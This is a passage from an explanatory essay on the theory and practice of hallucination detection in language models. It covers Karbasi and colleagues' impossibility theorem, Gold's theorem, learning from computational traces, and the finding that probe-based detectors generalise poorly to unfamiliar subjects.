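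The impossibility result also assumes that the model can make infinitely many statements. A chatbot with a maximum reply length can produce only finitely many replies. If each reply is one statement, a detector could report "hallucination" until every reply the model might give had appeared among the true examples. This method works in the limit for every collection, without any false examples, but it has no practical value. Seeing all those examples would take longer than anyone could wait, and the detector would reject even a truthful model until then.

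Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier question, whether the share of hallucinations is above some threshold. Ordinary statistical methods can already test this with a random sample of answers. If experts check about 300 answers and find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such questions is below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. This method doesn't need a list of possible worlds, but someone has to judge every answer in the sample, and the result applies only to the kinds of question sampled.

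### Are false examples necessary?

Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert feedback, especially false examples, is "fundamentally necessary" for detection. They think this explains why human feedback is important in training chatbots and why language models perform poorly as detectors. The theorems support collecting labelled errors, because these contain information that no number of true examples can supply. But the theorems don't show that a detector without such labels will do badly on ordinary questions.

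Some of the paper's assumptions make detection easier than it is in reality. The detector has unlimited computing power, its true examples contain no mistakes, and every statement is clearly true or false. Karbasi and colleagues argue that if detection fails even under these conditions, it should be more difficult in practice. But the paper also sets a stricter standard than real use requires, because the detector has to succeed in every possible world and catch every false statement. A real detector that caught 90% of errors with few false alarms would still be very useful, even though it wouldn't meet the paper's definition. Karpowicz similarly points out that the theorem doesn't rule out predicting hallucinations on average from signals inside a model.

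The comparison with training is also inexact. Karbasi and colleagues treat pretraining as learning from true examples alone, but pretraining text includes corrections, retractions and articles about common myths, so a language model has seen many false statements identified as false.

Gold's theorem has led to a similar dispute. Children rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labelled as wrong, so some people have argued that they must have innate knowledge of language. According to Johnson (2004), many people regard Gold's theorem as the mathematical form of this argument, although views differ about what exactly the theorem shows.

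Later theorems also show that other information can replace the false examples. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) describes a result by Peng, Saberi and Velegkas in which each true example comes with a computational trace, a record of the steps a machine takes when it accepts the example. With these traces, a learner can identify every collection of sets that Turing machines accept. In the archive example, a program for an archive with 4,000 files might compare each file number with 4,000, and the trace of this comparison would reveal the limit.

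*Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces* (Charikar and Kleinberg, 2026) shows that the traces can use a small set of symbols and don't have to come from a particular machine. The first half of Karbasi and colleagues' proof implies that a learner that identifies the truth from traces can also detect hallucinations, if it can test whether a statement belongs to its guess. This suggests that a detector may learn more from true statements with reasons attached than from true statements alone. But the theorems assume traces designed to be informative, and a real explanation may leave out the fact that matters.

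*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies another, easier task, in which the learner may give a short list of guesses and only one must be right. Two guesses are enough for the archive, one that it is endless and one that it stops at the largest file number seen so far. But these guesses disagree about every file with a higher number, so a detector that relies on them should answer "cannot tell" for those files.

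Most other follow-up work is about generating true statements, not detecting false ones. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows a model to keep making errors at a controlled rate, and shows that the model can then cover more of the true statements when the adversary permanently withholds a large part of them. A theory of detection that allowed a controlled error rate would be closer to what developers need.

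### Detectors on unfamiliar subjects

The positive theorem assumes that labels eventually cover every statement. Suppose instead that experts label only statements about medicine. Two possible worlds may agree on all of medicine but disagree about a point of law, and no number of medical labels will show which one is real. A detector trained on medicine can judge the legal statement only if something that marks errors in medicine also marks them in law, which has to be tested by experiment.

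Many learned detectors are probes, small programs that read a language model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). Developers train a probe on answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or not. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several detectors like these, and none did better than random guessing on data unlike their training data. The paper notes that new methods might change this and suggests that detectors aimed at narrower kinds of hallucination, or at specific passages within an answer, may do better.

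*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation for why a probe trained on one task can fail on another. A simple probe multiplies each number in the model's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If true and false answers in a new task differ only in ways the weights don't capture, they get the same average score. The paper finds that this is often the case when a probe is used on a different task. It also cites earlier work in which probes trained on two tasks failed on a third, so adding a second training task is not always enough.

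But the same paper found that probes did transfer between TriviaQA, SimpleQA and NQ, three sets of questions that all test recall of facts. A developer who trained a probe on one of these sets and tested it on another could easily overestimate how well it would work on other kinds of task.

Probes may transfer more easily to new models than to new subjects. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on labelled answers from each of five models and tested them on answers from the others. They transferred well, which suggests they respond to features of the text that different models share. This could save developers from labelling errors again for every new model, but they would still need labels for new subjects.

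A trained detector may score low on a new subject partly because the dataset is harder. SelfCheck-NLI, a version of SelfCheckGPT that doesn't learn from labelled errors, scored 92 on one dataset and only 53 on another in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors. To separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the dataset, a researcher could train a second detector on the new subject and compare both detectors on the same questions.

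Mixing several tasks in one test can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose half the answers in one task contain hallucinations, but only 5% do in another. A detector that can only recognise the task could give every answer in the first task the same high hallucination score and every answer in the second the same low one. With equal numbers of answers from each task, it would rank a hallucinated answer above a sound one 78% of the time, counting ties as half, despite being no better than chance within either task.

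*Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges a milder form of this problem. Its probes read the hidden states of a separate observer model, so they can check text without access to the model that wrote it. On RAGTruth, a collection of labelled answers based on supplied documents, the probe scored 0.894 when all tasks were pooled, but 0.859 when the scores for each task were averaged.

The training and test answers were different, but both came from RAGTruth and were labelled under the same rules. The paper warns that a good score alone can't show whether the probe has learned to recognise unsupported statements or has only learned those rules. It makes no claims about medicine, law or finance.
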